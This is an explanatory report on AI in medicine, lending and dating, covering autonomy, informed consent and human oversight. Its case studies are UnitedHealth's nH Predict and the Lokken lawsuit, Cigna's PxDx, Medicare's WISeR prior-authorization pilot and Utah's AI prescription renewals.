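# AI-driven decisions in medicine, lending and dating: personal autonomy, informed consent and human oversight

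## Autonomy, informed consent and the ways a machine can enter a decision

Software now influences many decisions that people once made alone or with one another. An insurer may use it to forecast how long a patient will need care, a bank to estimate whether an applicant will repay, and a dating app to choose which profiles a user sees first. Much of this software is artificial intelligence (AI) that learns patterns from past cases, though some follows rules written by a programmer. The debate about it centres on personal autonomy, informed consent and human oversight. Personal autonomy is the ability to form one's own aims and act on them, without deception, manipulation or undue control by others. Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives freely, understanding what matters to the choice. Human oversight means that a person monitors a system, judges its output and can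 intervene. Oversight matters most where consent gives little protection, such as when a bank employee can review a refusal that the applicant has no power to veto.

### The parts of autonomy

Policy documents that call for protecting autonomy often mean different things by the word. Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, traces the confusion to two separate conditions. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values and reasons are their own and do not come from manipulation or another distorting influence. Agency means that the person can act on them and has meaningful options. Each condition can usefully be divided in two, which gives four parts: accurate beliefs, values that are one's own, real options, and control over the outcome. A system can damage any one of these without affecting the others.

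The simplest way a machine can enter a decision is by changing what a person believes. Suppose a symptom checker wrongly reassures a patient with chest pain. She still wants to live and can still go to a hospital, but she stays at home because she believes she doesn't need treatment. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes a real case. Babylon Health's AI chatbot, part of a National Health Service doctors' service, had failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks, and in 2018 the UK's healthcare regulator raised concerns about it.

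Damage to values is harder to see. A dating app that mostly shows a user one type of person may in time teach the user to want that type. Prunkl calls this adaptive preference formation, in which people adjust what they want to what is on offer, and early studies suggest that recommendation algorithms can have this effect. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, add a related problem. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes, but recommenders usually learn from clicks, which record only the craving. Someone trying to give up a hopeless kind of romance may therefore keep seeing it unless the app offers a way to say "no more of these". Prunkl also draws on the philosopher John Christman, for whom a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it on critical reflection. On that account, finding out whether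 a system manipulates its users requires asking them and giving them time to reflect, as well as watching what they do.

People can lose options even when their beliefs and values are sound. Suppose a lender's scoring model reproduces an old pattern of discrimination, and the lender rejects a woman who would have repaid. She understands her finances and knows what she wants the money for, but she cannot get the loan. *AI governance must ask the right questions to protect human autonomy*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, lists this kind of exclusion among the ways AI erodes autonomy. Prunkl gives the medical parallel of racially biased algorithms that keep people from health care.

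Control is the part that people most easily overlook, because its loss can be comfortable. Imagine a hospital system that books a patient for the treatment with the best predicted survival without asking her. She is well informed, the hospital offers several treatments, and the one on her schedule may even be the one she would have picked. Yet she did not pick it. Laitinen and Sahlgren class well-meant decisions on another adult's behalf as paternalism, and count them as violations of autonomy that only weightier reasons can justify. They take four conditions for such a justification from biomedical ethics:

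- without interference, the person would face a substantial and preventable harm or loss of benefit;
- the interference is highly likely to prevent it;
- the likely benefit outweighs the risks of interfering;
- no less restrictive measure would do.

A hospital alarm that stops a dangerous infusion could meet all four, but a dating service that hides profiles for the user's own good would have difficulty meeting the first.

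One objection is that AI systems wrong people simply by judging each person by the records of others. Laitinen and Sahlgren reject this as a general claim. Human decision-makers generalise too, and a decision can still treat someone as an individual if it is based on sufficiently detailed information about the morally relevant facts about them. The objection therefore has to be assessed case by case. A credit model that uses little more than an applicant's postcode does not treat the applicant as an individual, but one that uses ten years of their payments might. Laitinen and Sahlgren concede that predictions based on the past serve people badly when those people change, and changing one's habits or character is part of leading an autonomous life.

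### Informed consent in the three fields

Medicine has the most developed device for protecting autonomy in a single decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats the term as shorthand for consent that is informed, voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to decide. Its usual elements are these:

- **Disclosure.** The professional tells the patient what matters. Courts have used three standards for how much that is: what the profession customarily mentions, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, or what this particular patient would.
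- **Understanding.** Telling is often not enough. Participants in clinical trials tend to overestimate the benefit to themselves, even after a plain explanation. Philosophers disagree on whether consent is valid when a patient has had a fair chance to understand and has not.
- **Voluntariness.** Nobody threatens to make the patient seriously worse off for refusing. Cases in which every alternative is bad are harder, because a desperate patient may choose freely among them and still feel that there was no choice.
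- **Competence.** The patient is able to understand and decide.

Another reference article titled *Informed Consent* gives a longer list from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. The list adds the professional's recommendation of a plan, and separates the patient's decision in favour of the plan from the authorization to carry it out. AI most often enters at the recommendation, since software may have produced some or all of it.

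The requirement for informed consent is strong in medicine partly because treatment enters the body and patients depend on people who know far more than they do. Past abuses also strengthened it. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments, made voluntary consent essential to research on humans, and from the 1970s bioethicists built the modern doctrine largely on autonomy. In the United States, treatment without consent can support a legal claim for negligence or battery. A competent Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life, and a patient who has agreed to surgery may change her mind. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a requirement that varies in strength. A routine blood draw needs no form or detailed explanation, while a risky, invasive or value-laden procedure needs much more of both. The doctrine alone therefore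 doesn't make clear whether a patient must be told that software helped to read her scan.

Informed consent requires little in lending. In most commercial transactions, neither side has a legal duty to disclose everything relevant or to check that the other has understood it, and a person who signs to sell a car cannot withdraw consent the next day. A borrower agrees to the terms of the loan and, somewhere in the paperwork, to a credit check. Lenders must tell applicants certain facts, but they seldom have to make sure that applicants understand how the score works. Esade lists whether borrowers understand automated credit assessments as an open problem in AI governance.

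In dating, informed consent to the machine's part is nearly absent. Consent matters a great deal between two people who meet, but it concerns what they do with each other. Users usually just click to accept the service's terms of use, and no professional has a duty to explain why the app showed one profile first. How strongly informed consent is required seems to depend on whether a decision involves the body and a professional relationship, and has little to do with how much the choice matters in a person's life, even though whom someone marries can matter more than most operations.

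In medicine, lending and dating, consent works mainly as a veto on what others may do to a person and does not entitle that person to what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of organ waiting lists, where a patient's fully autonomous wish for the next kidney does not create a right to it. Likewise, a patient can refuse an operation but cannot make an insurer pay for one by consenting to it. Someone whose request is refused needs a reason and recourse, meaning a realistic way to get a different outcome by correcting data, appealing or changing their circumstances.

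### Four positions a system can hold

The protection that consent or oversight can give depends on the machine's role in the decision. It may decide about a person, advise a professional, rank the options a person sees, or act on the person's behalf. Here, an automated decision is an outcome a system produces with no human judgment, or only nominal judgment. Decision support is a score, forecast or recommendation given to a professional who formally makes the decision.

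| Position | Medicine | Lending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides about a person | Software renews a prescription without a doctor | A lender's system refuses an online application | A service's software closes an account as fraudulent |
| Advises a professional | Software marks a suspicious area on a scan for a radiologist | A loan officer receives a credit score | A human matchmaker receives a shortlist of clients |
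| Ranks the options a person sees | A booking site orders the available doctors | A comparison site orders loan offers | An app orders profiles |
| Acts for the person | An AI assistant drafts and sends an appeal to an insurer | An AI assistant fills in and submits loan applications | A dating agent exchanges messages on a user's behalf |

When a system makes a decision, the person affected at least receives an outcome they can dispute. When it advises a professional, that person may see only the doctor or loan officer and not know that a system was involved. A system that ranks options has a subtler influence, because nobody refuses the user anything, but the order of the options and what is left out affect the user's choice. Irene Unceta, one of the Esade researchers, compares this to a classroom, where a person's decision to raise a hand depends on who else is in the room as well as on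 their own thoughts. A system that acts for someone may go beyond that person's wishes, and it often affects a third party who agreed to nothing, such as the stranger who reads a dating agent's messages.

A system can move between these positions without any change to its software. A credit score is advice when a loan officer weighs it against other facts, but it in effect determines the outcome if the bank refuses everyone below a cut-off. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which a human formally decides but largely follows the machine. It recommends that organisations treat a system as automated by default wherever staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

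### Human oversight and what weakens it

Three phrases describe the overseer's role. A human in the loop approves or changes each decision before it takes effect, like a doctor who signs every prescription that software proposes. A human on the loop lets the system run, monitors it and intervenes when something looks wrong, as when a lender's staff watch a stream of automatic approvals. A human in command, such as a hospital board or a dating company's management, decides whether to use the system at all, for what purposes and when to switch it off. An organisation can have all three, or have someone in command and nobody looking at individual cases. Staff on the loop often check only a sample of decisions, and the EDPS points out that harm may already have occurred by the time they look and that decisions outside the sample go unchecked.

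None of the three phrases indicates whether human oversight is effective. To assess that, the EDPS relies on four conditions from research by Sarah Sterz and colleagues: the overseer needs a technical means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer who must meet a quota, or who fears blame for departing from the score, can fail the last two conditions even when an override button is available. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) calls for oversight in proportion to risk, with more formal and robust processes where a decision could seriously affect people's rights. Several laws define meaningful human involvement in their own ways. Here it means review by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result.

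Even a reviewer who has all of this may defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers have found it in experienced radiologists as well as novices. It is strongest where the material is specialised, because the reviewer feels unqualified to object, and time pressure makes it worse. The EDPS reasons that if the reviewer accepts an output mainly because a computer produced it, the decision is equivalent to an automated one.

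Deskilling, a slower process, is the loss of a person's own ability through reliance on a system. It can happen to the professional or to the person whom the decision concerns. Prunkl lists loss of competence to make decisions, in social, medical or financial settings, among the threats to agency. A doctor who no longer reads scans unaided becomes a weaker check on the software that reads them. In 1983 the engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the irony that designers automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask the operator to monitor whether the machine is doing it well. Laitinen and Sahlgren follow the philosopher John Danaher, who holds that whether a lost skill matters depends on the task's role in a person's life, whether the person may need to do it without help, and whether the loss spreads to other areas. A borrower with a reliable calculator loses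 little by forgetting how to calculate interest by hand, but losing the habit of asking what one wants from a partner could affect many other areas of life.

### When automation adds to autonomy

There is a serious case that automation enlarges autonomy, largely by giving people more options. A patient who lives far from any clinic can renew a routine prescription at midnight instead of joining a waiting list. A loan applicant who gets an answer in minutes can try another lender before a house sale falls through. Automation may also spare people arbitrary human judgments. A loan officer can be tired or dislike an accent, whereas a fixed model applies the same criteria to everyone, and an auditor can test it on thousands of cases. Adding a human reviewer does not always improve decisions. The EDPS cites a warning from Rebecca Crootof and colleagues that systems combining humans and algorithms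 can have both the slowness and bias of humans and the inflexibility of algorithms.

Laitinen and Sahlgren add that recommendations support autonomy when they offer meaningful alternatives and are clearly presented as recommendations. Handing over a task can itself be an autonomous act, particularly if it frees time for something the person values more. Similarly, in medicine, many patients prefer to leave certain decisions to their doctor, and some bioethicists regard informed consent as a right that a patient may waive.

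This case has merit, but much of it assumes that the person chose the system. Danaher's reassurance that people keep some control over their use of AI concerns assistants, which they can stop using, but a mortgage applicant does not choose the bank's model. Consistency also has a drawback, because a flawed model repeats its error for every applicant, whereas a second loan officer might have disagreed with the first. Laitinen and Sahlgren endorse "meta-autonomy", the idea that people should keep the power to decide which decisions to make themselves. This idea is compatible with both sides of the argument, and it requires mechanisms for consent and transparency. The answers to five questions determine whether people have that power in a given case and what protects them if they do not.

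1. Does the person know that a machine is involved?
2. Can they refuse it, without losing the care, the loan or the service altogether?
3. Can they get a reason that is specific enough to check?
4. Can they get the outcome changed?
5. Does a human with time, information and authority decide?

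## Algorithms that limit insured care: nH Predict and Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 or over and some people with disabilities. Members can stay in traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, or join a Medicare Advantage plan, which a private insurer runs under government contract. The private plans make heavy use of prior authorization, in which an insurer must approve a treatment before paying for it. Virtually all of their members need it for some services, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the US health policy organisation KFF. Insurers also review care that is under way and can stop paying for it. Informed consent mainly lets patients refuse treatment, so it is of little use to them when an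 insurer refuses to pay or stops paying.

### How nH Predict works

The best-known algorithm in this field is nH Predict, which forecasts how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. Its maker, naviHealth, began managing such care for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth the following year. The tool applies to stays in skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or rehabilitation. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes the database behind it. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, describes what the staff do with the result. Together they give this sequence:

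1. **Comparison.** The software compares the new patient with a database of about six million past patients.
2. **Forecast.** From similar cases it estimates the length of stay, along with the patient's likely recovery, the amount of therapy, the help needed at home and the risk of a return to hospital.
3. **Review date.** A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the forecast to help choose when to check whether the patient still qualifies for coverage.
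4. **Decision.** On that date the coordinator either extends coverage or refers the case to a medical director, a physician who can end it.
5. **End of payment.** If coverage ends, the patient receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, and must then appeal, pay for further days or leave.

Patients who sued UnitedHealth allege that the forecast in effect replaced the physician's judgment. According to the law firm DLA Piper's (2025) summary of their complaint, the company relied on comparisons with similar patients regardless of what the treating doctor recommended. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that, according to internal naviHealth documents, the company aimed in 2023 to keep stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. One percent of a 20-day forecast is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, a coordinator could meet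 it only by treating the forecast as the discharge date. If it applied to an average over many patients, a coordinator could let one patient stay longer than forecast only if another left earlier.

UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict is a planning aid and does not decide coverage. It says that naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators can approve care but cannot deny it. Only naviHealth's medical directors, who number about 122, can issue a denial, and the company says they do so after examining the patient's clinical information, without relying on the forecast. It says the forecast helps staff and families prepare for discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. UnitedHealth adds that coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorization since May 2023, so any remaining use would be during stays that have already begun.

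### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. According to allegations recounted by HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and stopped when the algorithm indicated he was done. His family disagreed and paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that a plan insured by one of its affiliates covered Lokken, that his records show the fractures and that he had physical therapy in early July 2022. It also admits that the plan did not cover the services he received after the denial, and that appeals followed on his behalf. It denies that nH Predict replaced physicians.

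Lokken's estate and other patients or their families brought the case in federal court in Minnesota, and seek to represent everyone in the same position. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim held that federal law overrides most of their claims but let two contract claims continue, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). UnitedHealthcare promises in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" will make coverage decisions. The court will therefore examine whether the company kept that promise, not whether Lokken medically needed more days.

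In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) granted the plaintiffs access to much of the evidence they wanted. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians. The company must also produce records about its internal AI Review Board, the savings it projected when it bought naviHealth, and how naviHealth evaluated and paid its coordinators. The records on coordinators could settle whether the 1% target existed and what happened to those who missed it. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the tool's data, rules, source code or medical guidelines, so the plaintiffs may learn what the company wanted from the forecasts without being able to test them.

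The court made no finding on whether nH Predict decides coverage and left that argument for later. It cited an October 2024 US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is stronger evidence than an allegation, but it concerns denials as a whole. Because the insurer introduced the contractor and the software at the same time, the doubling alone does not show how much each contributed.

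The case is still far from trial. In August, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) asked for permission to add a defence based on the filed rate doctrine, which broadly stops courts from awarding damages that would alter a price filed with a regulator. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins allowed the change on 1 September and extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). Her *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of the whole group, and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. Both dates may have moved, because the September ruling invited the parties to propose new ones. Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar suit,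 in which the *Scheduling Order* (2026) allows filings on class certification until April 2027.

### What the "90% error rate" measures

In the Lokken complaint, the plaintiffs allege that 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Social media posts often present this figure as nH Predict's error rate. But the plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so the figure is almost useless for estimating how often the insurer was wrong.

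Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, and patients appeal 20 of them and win 18, or 90%. Nobody has re-examined the other 9,980, so the error rate across all 10,000 could be anywhere from 0.18% (18 errors), if all the unappealed denials were correct, to 99.98% (9,998 errors), if they were all wrong.

It's hard to narrow this range by reasoning about who appeals. Families with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the unchallenged denials would be correct more often than the challenged ones. But a frail patient with no relatives nearby may give up even with a strong case. A reversal also doesn't always prove that the denial was an error, since, as KFF points out, the appeal may have supplied documents missing from the original request. Even a perfect count of wrongful denials would measure the insurer's decisions, not nH Predict's accuracy. Calculating the tool's error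 rate would require comparing its forecasts with the days that patients turned out to need, including forecasts that were too long, which no patient would have reason to appeal.

Official figures give tighter limits because more people appealed. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, gives the inspector general's figures for rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals. The last two columns of the table show the results of the calculation above for each set of figures, with every full or partial reversal counted as an error.

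| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals reversed | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged in Lokken | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2024 (KFF) | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Skilled nursing admission (HHS OIG) | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation admission (Healthcare Dive) | about a third | 43% | about 14% | about 81% |
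| Long-term hospital admission (Healthcare Dive) | about a third | 36% | about 12% | about 79% |

On these assumptions, at least one in six refusals of nursing facility admission was wrong, even if all the refusals that patients did not appeal were correct. That is a serious failing, and it is better supported than the 90% figure. The table also shows that a reversal rate can be misleading on its own. Patients won 95% of nursing appeals and only 43% of rehabilitation appeals, but the minimum error rates are similar, at 17% and 14%, because a larger share of rehabilitation patients appealed.

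The inspector general found that naviHealth handled half of all nursing facility requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers later reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. However, these were requests for admission, whereas Lokken lost coverage during a stay. The figures also date from June 2024, more than a year after naviHealth stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization, if UnitedHealth's account is true. In that case, some other fault in naviHealth's reviews led to the 97% reversal rate, and removing the algorithm did not fix it. The inspector general asks whether insurers properly train and oversee the contractors they hire.

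Denial rates can also mislead when comparing insurers, because some receive more requests per member than others. KFF found that UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of prior authorization requests in 2024, the highest share among the large insurers, while Humana denied 5.8%. But UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and Humana 2.2, so each company issued about 13 denials per 100 members. An insurer that requires approval for many routine services will approve most of them and have a low denial rate, even if its members are refused just as often.

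### Cigna's PxDx and the one-second review

UnitedHealth's defence is that a physician makes each denial. But a physician's involvement doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews the patient's file. In a case against Cigna, another large insurer, the plaintiffs allege that a system called PxDx let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. A doctor working at that pace could not have read any of the files. If the allegation is correct, these were automated decisions that doctors only signed.

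Cigna and other insurers have maintained that they never use AI to deny claims or care, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. Even if true, this does not address the allegation, which is about how long doctors spent on each claim. The allegation would be the same whether a learning algorithm or a simple list of rules produced the batches.

On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to approve a class of 3 million members, as Hoff (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360. They argued that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) from April gave Cigna until 23 December to oppose the request and the plaintiffs until February 2027 to reply. The plaintiffs filed the request two weeks after the date set in that order, so the later deadlines may also have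 been postponed.

### WISeR brings prior authorization to traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare used to require prior authorization for only a few services. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, began testing it more widely in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, will run for six years. It covers 13 types of service that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections for back pain, nerve-stimulating implants and skin substitutes for wounds. Emergency care is exempt, as are treatments where a delay could put the patient at substantial risk.

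CMS has a real spending problem. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites KFF's finding that average Medicare spending per skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Spending on skin substitutes totaled $10.3 billion that year. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so doctors earn more by providing more. Before WISeR, nobody checked most of these treatments in advance.

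CMS hired one technology company for each state. A doctor's office uploads the patient's records to the company's portal, and software quickly approves requests that meet Medicare's existing criteria. A person reviews the rest, and under the pilot's rules only a licensed clinician may recommend that Medicare not pay. Doctors may skip the advance request, but the same company then reviews the claim after treatment and can reject it, which may leave the patient with the bill, as HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* explains. A patient who wants Medicare to pay therefore has no practical way to avoid the review.

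The companies earn more when Medicare spends less. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot, calling this incentive "perverse" in the lawsuit. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the EFF claims that vendors can collect up to 20% of the savings from denied care. For a skin substitute at the 2024 average, that would be up to $4,240. Before the launch, Jeannie Fuglesten Biniek, a Medicare expert at KFF, raised the same concern in The Spokesman-Review's *Pilot program aims to cut waste in Medicare with AI*, though she also thought AI could make these decisions faster and more accurate.

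Early approval rates were low. Officials in Texas estimated that 62% of requests there were approved at the first attempt. In Washington, approvals made up 47% of one contractor's decisions up to 30 March, according to a white paper that HEALTH CARE un-covered describes. Critics contrast these rates with Medicare Advantage, where insurers approved about 92% of requests in full in 2024, but the comparison is unfair because CMS chose services for WISeR that it already suspected of overuse. The older and narrower prior authorization in traditional Medicare is a closer match, and reviewers there approved about 77% of requests in 2024. WISeR's early rates are well below that, though doctors' offices new to the paperwork may account for some of the gap. Humata Health, the vendor in Oklahoma, reports an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases, but this covers only cases in which the clinical data supports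 approval, so it isn't comparable with the other rates.

WISeR has delayed or blocked treatment for some patients. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher who has regular spinal injections at a clinic two and a half hours away. Under WISeR he needed an extra trip to get one injection, and when the clinic asked him to come again to fill out a form, he did not go. The University of Washington's medical system had nearly 100 patients waiting for injections. CMS promises decisions within 72 hours, but an executive at an Ohio urology practice estimated that requests took two weeks. Fu's *New Medicare program using AI leaves WA patients in pain* describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle who can barely walk 100 yards. A reviewer rejected one component of his treatment plan, which blocked the whole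 procedure.

Doctors receive reasons for refusals, and some have been specific enough to reveal mistakes. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the denial cited numbness. An Arizona doctor requested an injection in the neck and received a refusal about the mid-back. Doctors suspect that AI garbled the records. Humata's chief executive said he had not heard of any such errors, and a hurried human reviewer could have made the same mistakes. The cause matters less to the patient than whether somebody corrects the error promptly, and doctors in Arizona reported spending over an hour on the phone to arrange a conversation with a reviewer, then waiting weeks for it.

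Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre that runs the pilot, defended WISeR, saying that it "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care" and that contractors were clearing the payment backlogs. CMS also stresses that WISeR leaves Medicare's coverage criteria unchanged. The agency does seem to have supervised the vendors. Records obtained by the EFF show that within three months CMS had asked at least four of the six vendors for information or for plans to correct problems, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

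The best evidence so far on the pilot's effect comes from a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in October 2026. They compared the change in use of the targeted services in the six states with the change in the rest of the country, from the two years before the launch to the six months after. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level and the other services by 19.5%. WISeR clearly reduced treatment, but Neprash said that they cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The study also compares AI-assisted prior authorization with no prior authorization, so it cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the paperwork. A patient like Curry, who gave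 up before a new request was made, would add to the fall in treatment without appearing in any count of denials.

### How sorting cases affects who is refused

Insurers and WISeR's vendors defend their software in nearly the same words. UnitedHealth's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters in July that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. Cohere Health, the vendor in Texas, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals. Stacie Sutter, an executive at a company that handles billing for hospitals and doctors, told TechTarget that this is technically true. But the software selects which cases a clinician reviews, and a request it approves immediately can no longer be refused at that stage.

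An insurer can increase refusals by changing the software's settings, even if clinicians make every refusal. Suppose clinicians refuse 20% of the requests that reach them. If the software approves 800 of 1,000 requests, the clinicians refuse 40 of the remaining 200. If the insurer tightens the settings so that the software approves only 500, the clinicians refuse 100 of the remaining 500, more than twice as many. The increase would be smaller if the additional requests were stronger and the clinicians noticed, but automation bias makes that less likely, because a reviewer may take the software's referral as a sign that something is wrong. The same arithmetic also supports the insurers, because without software, clinicians refusing at the same rate would review all 1,000 requests and refuse 200.

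UnitedHealth itself says coordinators use nH Predict to help set review dates, which gives the tool a comparable influence. If each review carried a 10% chance of ending coverage, a patient with four reviews in a month would face a risk of about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). A short forecast that led to earlier and more frequent reviews would therefore make a denial more likely, even if no medical director looked at the forecast. UnitedHealth responds that coordinators set the schedule by their own clinical judgment and that Medicare requires periodic assessments in any case. The forecast's influence depends mainly on how often coordinators depart from it.

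Neither doctors nor patients can easily check the sorting. Sutter says insurers often treat their criteria as proprietary and can change them, so a doctor's office may spend hours adding clinical detail without knowing whether any of it will help. She wants insurers to publish approval, denial and reversal rates separately for requests that the software referred to a clinician and for those it did not. Michelle Mello, a co-author of a Stanford study, told KFF Health News that a system trained on an insurer's past decisions could repeat that insurer's wrongful denials, although her team also found benefits.

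### Rules that require a clinician to decide

Since the 2024 plan year, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria, and may use prior authorization only to confirm a diagnosis or establish that care is medically necessary. According to the analysis on Mondaq, a 2024 federal rule also means that AI should not be the sole basis for a denial. The duty to follow Medicare's criteria may matter more for a tool like nH Predict, because those criteria do not include how long similar patients stayed in a nursing facility. Medicare covers a stay if the individual patient needs skilled care every day and can in practice get it only there.

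The national figures show no clear effect of the federal rules. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 7.4% of requests in 2022, 6.4% in 2023 and 7.7% in 2024, the first year the criteria applied. Patients who appealed still won more than 80% of the time. The rules may have prevented some bad denials without visibly changing these totals, which combine every kind of service and do not record whether software played a part. CMS began a pilot this year to collect figures by plan and service, and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. The inspector general wants CMS to collect data on each request, including which contractor handled it.

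Several states have passed laws of their own, and the wording differs. California's SB 1120, an early one, calls for clinicians to lead individual assessments. Maryland and Nebraska prohibit insurers from denying, delaying or modifying care solely because of an algorithm's determination. An insurer could argue that a denial signed by a doctor was not based solely on the algorithm, even if the doctor spent a second on it. Arizona's HB 2175 leaves less room for that argument because it requires a medical director to review each prior authorization denial individually and use independent medical judgment. However, the insurer still controls how many cases the director receives in a day.

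It is unclear how far these laws have changed insurers' behaviour. Their reach is also limited because the federal law that blocked most of the Lokken claims overrides much state regulation of Medicare Advantage. The Trump administration has sought to override state rules on AI more broadly. UnitedHealth subsidiaries have filed patents on technology that could write prior authorization requests, rule on them, appeal the refusals and review the appeals. The patents do not show that the companies use the technology, but such a system could handle a dispute over a patient's care from start to finish, involving a clinician only where the law requires one.

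## AI that renews and writes prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced that it would let an AI system renew some prescriptions, a task that state and federal laws reserve for licensed professionals. The system belongs to Doctronic, a New York startup that also offers video visits with human doctors. In the pilot's first phase, a doctor checks every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. If the results are good enough, the state will let Doctronic drop that check in stages, and the renewals will become automated decisions. In October the company Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI diagnoses acne and writes the first prescription for it.

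### From request to renewal

Doctronic described the process in a proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. A patient who needs more of her blood pressure tablets goes through these steps:

1. **Location and notice.** She confirms that she is physically in Utah. Doctronic must tell her that she is dealing with generative AI, how it will use her data and where to complain to the state. She has to acknowledge this before going further.
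2. **Identity.** She opens a free account, and an outside service verifies who she is.
3. **Choice of prescription.** She picks from a list of her earlier prescriptions, according to Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026), and photographs the label or pill bottle. The software checks the details against Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records.
4. **Clinical questions.** The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent laboratory tests and changes in her health.
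5. **Renewal or referral.** If her answers fit the medical guidelines, the AI recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, it refers her to a doctor licensed in Utah.

The service covers about 190 common drugs and costs $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The AI cannot start a new drug or change a dose, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. The list leaves out controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also lists drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring as excluded. This seems to conflict with the drug list, which includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. The memo also mentions kidney tests as relevant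 to metformin.

### What the state waived

Utah's legislature created the Office in 2024 so that companies could test AI products that existing rules would block. The Office can suspend a state rule for up to 12 months, with possible extensions, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. For Doctronic, the state agreed not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed medical practice.

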